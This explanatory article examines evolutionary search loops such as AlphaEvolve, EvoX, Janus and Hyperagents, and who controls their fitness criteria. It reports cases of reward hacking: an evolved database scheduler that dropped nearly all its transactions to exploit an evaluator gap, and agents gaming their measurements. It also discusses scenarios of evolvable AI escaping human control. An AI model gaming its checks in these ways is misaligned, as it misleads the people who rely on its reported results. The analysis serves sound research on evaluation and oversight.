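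A company could fairly easily tag the code that AlphaEvolve produces. Google's tutorial for the service shows the two markers that enclose the code the search may rewrite, and the service already records each candidate's parents. The company would mainly have to copy the winning candidate's identifier into its own record of code changes. Google cannot do this for customers, because they install the winning program on their own systems, where Google may not see whether it stays in use.

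Random sampling could work for merged models but would be less useful for evolved code. If evolved code made up 0.002% of a company's lines, a reviewer would have to check about 50,000 random lines to expect to find one. Companies would therefore have to tag evolved code when they release it, and none of the companies in this section has published totals from such tags.

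## Who sets the fitness criteria

Companies publish too little for anyone to calculate what share of deployed software came from evolutionary search, but researchers describe their search loops in enough detail to show who controlled each of the six parts. The table covers the three main kinds of loop and three later systems, EvoX, Janus and Hyperagents, whose developers handed more of the work to machines. "People" means that people made the choice or wrote the rule, even if a computer then applied it thousands of times.

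| System | Starting material | Search space | Variation | Fitness criterion | Parent choice | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary merging | People | People | Machine | People | People | People |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | People | People | Machine | People | People | None |
| AlphaEvolve | People | People | Machine | People, or both | People | People |
| EvoX | People | People | Machine | People | Both | None reported |
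| Janus | People | People | Machine | Both | People | None reported |
| Hyperagents | People | People | Machine | People | People, or both | People |

Two entries depend on the setting. AlphaEvolve's users can let a language model grade qualities such as simplicity, and Hyperagents let the system rewrite its rule for choosing parents in one side experiment. The search-space column slightly overstates human control, since a language model's training also limits what it will write.

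The systems differ only in the last three columns. The criterion and the choice of parents are easy to confuse because both usually rely on the same score, which affects which candidates have descendants and determines which one the team takes at the end. A machine can take over the choice of parents while people keep control of the final selection.

### Evolving the selection rule

In most loops, developers fix the rule for choosing parents before the search begins. A rule that works well early on may stop working later, so *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite it during the search.

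A strategy in EvoX makes three choices at each step: which earlier candidate becomes the parent, which others to show the language model for inspiration, and what kind of edit to request (a small refinement, a redesign, or an edit of any kind). The search starts with random choices. After every tenth of the total step budget, EvoX checks how much the best score has risen. If the rise is below a threshold, GPT-5 writes a new strategy from a prompt containing an earlier strategy that did well and a summary of the archive, including how spread out the scores are and how long ago the last real gain came. EvoX checks that the new strategy is valid, then continues the search from the same archive.

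Strategies need a score of their own, so that the model has good ones to copy. If the best score rises from $s_{\text{start}}$ to $s_{\text{end}}$ during a window of $W$ steps, the strategy in use gets

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1 + s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}.$$

People wrote this formula, and it reflects their judgement of what counts as good progress. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting point, because late gains are usually harder. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts more than four times as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

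One of the test tasks was to write a filter for a noisy signal. The evaluator combined four goals into one score: staying close to the signal, smoothness, a short delay, and few false changes of trend. With random selection throughout, the score rose only from 0.499 to 0.530 in 100 iterations. EvoX also began with random selection, stalled, and at iteration 20 switched to refining the best filter, which didn't help. At iteration 40 it switched to picking parents by their rank on individual goals and pairing them with programs that were strong where the parent was weak. For example, a very smooth filter with a long delay might be paired with a fast one. This produced the largest single gain, 0.119. EvoX later moved to bolder redesigns and then to small refinements, and its final score was 34.1% higher than with random selection.

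From iteration 40, a filter with a mediocre overall score could be chosen as a parent because it was unusually smooth. The system had changed how parents were chosen, but it could not change the combined score that ranked the results. People had decided how that score balanced the four goals.

Liu and colleagues report that EvoX, starting each time from random selection, beat OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on most of 196 tasks. They ran each method only three times per setting, too few for a firm ranking. Evolving the selection rule also does not protect against a faulty evaluator, since an EvoX program exploited the Cloudcast simulator. People chose the evaluator, the formula for $J$, the window length, the threshold for changing strategy and the three kinds of edit.

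In a side experiment with Hyperagents, the evolving agents also wrote the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the newest agent choose the parents at each step. They ran each version five times on paper review and robot rewards. The average test score was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 when the agents could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

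In all five runs, the agents reinvented versions of a textbook method, the upper confidence bound, within the first few rounds. It adds a bonus to the score of any candidate that has had few children, so it serves much the same purpose as the hand-written rule. The agents then added more bonuses, for diversity and for recent candidates, but they have not yet clearly improved on the human rule they reinvented. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resulting rules became too complicated and sensitive.

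### Evolving stand-in evaluators

Checking AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices takes less than a millisecond, but testing a fast-charging recipe on physical battery cells takes about four days, and simulating congestion in a large network takes 11 to 27 hours. A search that needs thousands of such slow evaluations would take too long, so engineers often train a faster model, usually called a proxy, to predict the results and let the search use its predictions.

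A fixed proxy can mislead the search. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Janus* with green fluorescent protein, for which biologists have measured the brightness of many variants. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein and searched for brighter ones. As the search moved away from the natural sequence, it favoured variants whose brightness the proxy overestimated, so predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

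Janus evolves the proxies along with the candidates. It works as follows.

1. A language model reads the task description and writes an evaluator, a program that predicts how good a candidate is. It can include equations and special cases from its knowledge of the field. Janus then adjusts the numbers in the program to fit the real results so far.
2. Janus scores each evaluator on how well it ranks candidates whose real results are known.
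3. A group of the best evaluators scores each new candidate. Evaluators whose earlier recommendations worked out for similar candidates get more weight.
4. Janus sends a few candidates to the real evaluator. It favours those with high predictions but also picks some that are uncertain or unusual, and now and then one that no evaluator has ranked.
5. Janus throws the prediction away, and the real result alone decides whether a candidate joins the population of possible parents.

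The score in step 2 is

$$F = \lambda_R\,(1 - R_k) + \lambda_N\,N_k + \lambda_\rho\,\rho.$$

$R_k$ is how far the best candidate in the evaluator's top $k$ falls short of the best one known. $N_k$ measures how well the evaluator's order for its top $k$ matches the true order, and $\rho$ measures how well the two orders agree over the whole list. The first two terms get most of the weight because misjudging poor candidates does little harm.

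The team compared Janus with a search that evolved only the candidates and sent every one to the real evaluator. The next table gives the number of real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

| Task | Candidates only | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 |
| Separating wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
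| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The reduction averaged 59.1% across three runs per task. When the team switched off the evolution of evaluators, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task and from 656% to 430% on the light task. The runs varied widely, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

People fixed the real evaluator, the weights in the formula for $F$, and the number of real evaluations allowed. Janus therefore lets the machine reject candidates but not approve them. A candidate that the proxies wrongly rank low may never reach the real evaluator, and then it can't have descendants. If all the proxies share a mistake, the occasional unranked candidate is the only safeguard. The "real" evaluators in these experiments were also models that people had built. In the battery task, for example, the search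 used the simulation package PyBaMM, so even a perfect proxy would only have matched the simulation.

### Language models as judges

Some goals, such as the quality of an essay or the clarity of a program, have no formula or simulator. AlphaEvolve's users can ask a language model to grade candidates on such goals, but tests of this approach give it modest support at best. Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a language model that predicted each candidate's score directly from a prompt with up to 50 earlier programs and their results. The language model did worse than Janus on all five tasks and used about eight times as many tokens per real evaluation.

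The Hyperagents experiments contain better evidence, because the judge itself was evolving and people supplied the right answers. In olympiad grading, an agent reads a proof and gives it one of four grades, and its score is how often its grades match those of human experts. ProofAutoGrader, an existing automatic grader, matched the experts 56.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues started from it and evolved a version that matched them 60.1% of the time.

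Most of the gain came from proofs that the experts had marked as almost correct. The published figures imply there were about 162 of these. ProofAutoGrader marked 98 of them as fully correct, and the evolved grader still marked 70 as correct. If a search for proofs used ProofAutoGrader as its only criterion, about 60% of nearly correct proofs would get full marks, and selection would not favour a complete proof over one with a well-hidden gap. The evolved grader would reduce this to about 43%, but it would also recognise somewhat fewer of the truly correct proofs.

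An evolving judge can also fail in more obvious ways. In one run on paper review, an agent predicted that the conference had accepted 99% of the papers, and its accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. The system had already written its own check for lopsided predictions, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction.

Both tasks scored agents against human decisions. The paper-review score measures agreement with past conference acceptances and does not directly measure the quality of a review. If reviewers favoured fashionable topics in the past, the highest-scoring agent would favour them too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that optimising against such data can amplify its biases, and that the model may remember which papers a conference accepted.

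### The scheduler that skipped its work

People wrote the criterion in full for the most instructive failure, which happened on the database task in the budget study by Oved and colleagues. A transaction is a small job, such as moving money between two accounts. Some can run at the same time, while others have to wait because they touch the same data, so a good order finishes the whole batch sooner. The time to finish is known as the makespan, and the evaluator's score is

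$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + \text{makespan}}.$$

Each program had to schedule three workloads of 100 transactions. Before scoring a schedule, the evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in the list the program returned, but it didn't check that the list contained all 100.

| Strategy | Best score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 |
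| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 99. It passed the validity check and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. The evaluator's author wanted short makespans for complete workloads, but the validity check did not require a program to schedule every transaction.

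A score that high makes people suspicious. OpenEvolve's program is more worrying. It completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third, which put its score only 13% above that of the best legitimate schedule, and a reader of a results table would probably take that for ordinary progress.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the trick, so a team that ran it three times would have had roughly a 15% chance of seeing it. Those two runs were still enough to distort AdaEvolve's average score, which was 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both cheating programs scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would make AdaEvolve's typical result the worst of the three.

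Oved and colleagues kept the faulty scores in their tables so that readers could compare them with earlier work, and explained the flaw in an appendix. The flaw is easy to fix by having the evaluator count the transactions, but somebody has to think of that check first. A criterion that worked in a small search may also fail in a larger one, because more attempts find rarer loopholes. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper likewise reports that an agent could raise its score by gaming the measurement instead of doing the task better.

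A faulty test can also reject good work, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. A wrong rejection loses one candidate, but a loophole does more harm in an evolutionary loop because a candidate that exploits it can become a parent and pass the trick to its offspring.

Zhang and colleagues treat this as an ongoing risk and an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Partly to prevent such gaming, they kept the evaluation fixed in Hyperagents and reserved separate tasks for the final test. An agent therefore can't rewrite the test or see the final questions, but it can still exploit a flaw in the tasks it practises on.

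### Does breeding count as design?

Since people wrote the final criterion in nearly every system in the first table, the loops look like artificial selection. Sceptics and several evolutionary biologists disagree about whether that makes them a form of design. The dispute began when Boudry and Friederich published a paper answering Hendrycks. The biologists pushed back in *Evolvable AI*, and Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that he then submitted a condensed version of his reply to the same journal. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists that commentary under the title "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". The title says "not yet" because the sceptics' claim is about how people develop AI today, and they do not say that AI could never escape human control.

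Their main argument rests on who controls reproduction, and an essay on the website HumanProgress illustrates it with dogs. Breeders put down dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so most dogs are safe around people. Breeders who wanted aggression towards other animals produced pit bulls and rottweilers. In both cases, the dogs' traits depend on what the breeders wanted. Similarly, Google's engineers chose the goal of reducing stranded resources, although AlphaEvolve, not a person, came up with the rule that recovers them.

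*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* divides control in a similar way. In its model, people control the fitness function, which determines how many descendants each program has, while the programs determine what those descendants are like. This is consistent with the sceptics' view of who selects, but people can select only among the descendants that the programs produce.

The dog analogy is imperfect because breeders can notice a bite and select against aggression even if it was never on their list. The evaluators in these loops penalise only what their designers thought of, and in the scheduling task the bad trait passed the check and raised the score. Breeders also get traits they never chose, such as the breathing trouble that came with bulldogs' flat faces. A sceptic can reply that people noticed the scheduler's trick and nobody installed the program, which is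 how breeding corrects itself. That is a fair description of the extreme case, but it is less reassuring about OpenEvolve's program, whose gain was small enough to look genuine.

The biologists' worry is broader. According to an announcement of their paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, developers will probably select evolvable AI for ever greater cognitive capacity, as measured by benchmarks, and this may erode control over the systems. This could happen even with people in charge of every benchmark, because selecting for intelligence could also produce systems that are harder to supervise. The experiments only partly support this worry. They show that selection finds loopholes in a criterion, but none of them measured whether evolved agents became harder to control.

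Customers and competitors also select among the results after the search loop has finished. Hendrycks describes a hypothetical future in which companies give their AI agents a goal and a few restrictions. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it usually does better, and rivals copy it. Each company sets its own criterion, but the one that spreads is one that most of them might have preferred nobody to use.

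People prefer products that serve them, and this preference shapes the market where buyers can see what they are getting. A warehouse manager can see that collecting orders takes less time, but can't easily see whether the evaluator behind the new algorithm had a gap like the missing count of transactions. Governments can also punish companies for the behaviour that Hendrycks fears, as they do now, which would lower the second company's profits. His story assumes that fines are too small or too rare to matter, which is sometimes true. He offers the story as an illustration and says that it is far from certain.

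A third objection to the sceptics is that people may stop writing the criteria. In the same story, managers check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks after months without a correction. Their instructions also become vaguer, from a detailed description of each advertisement to a request for a new campaign like the successful ones. Oversight of evolutionary loops could weaken in the same way. Suppose a careful review of one evaluator takes a day. A company that starts ten searches a year could easily do the reviews, but one that starts 5,000 would need about 20 full-time reviewers and would be tempted to let a language model review or write the evaluators.

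Language models already write useful proxies in Janus and selection rules in EvoX. Zhang and colleagues list the tasks and the evaluation protocol among the parts that future systems might change for themselves, and they warn that self-improving systems may one day change faster than people can audit them.

People will probably give up control of the final criterion last, for a practical reason. A loop that can edit its own criterion can get a perfect score by making the test easier, which makes the result useless. This is presumably why Janus checks its proxies against real results. Google would gain nothing from a scheduling rule that only appeared to save capacity, and it measured the saving on live machines. This protection depends on measuring real results, so it is weak for goals like good research or good advice, where the only quick measure is another judgement. Those are also the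 goals for which people are most tempted to use a machine-made criterion.

The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed with one another. Müller and colleagues propose to control when AI systems can replicate, treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures to work against deception. A sceptic could support all of this, since it would keep the reproduction of AI systems under human control.

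The remaining dispute is mostly about how close the danger is. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, the biologists think that evolvable AI could depart from human goals long before machines match people at every task, because a system that copies itself efficiently would eventually take energy and computing power that people need. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that this scenario is further off than the biologists suggest.

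The evidence from the loops in the first table favours the sceptics. All six ran inside experiments or products that people had set up, on budgets that people had chosen, and no candidate could gain more computing power for itself by doing well. If the teams had stopped paying for the computers, every lineage would have ended. People therefore controlled reproduction in these loops, but a loop under complete human control can still produce a scheduler that does 1% of its work, a trait that nobody chose.
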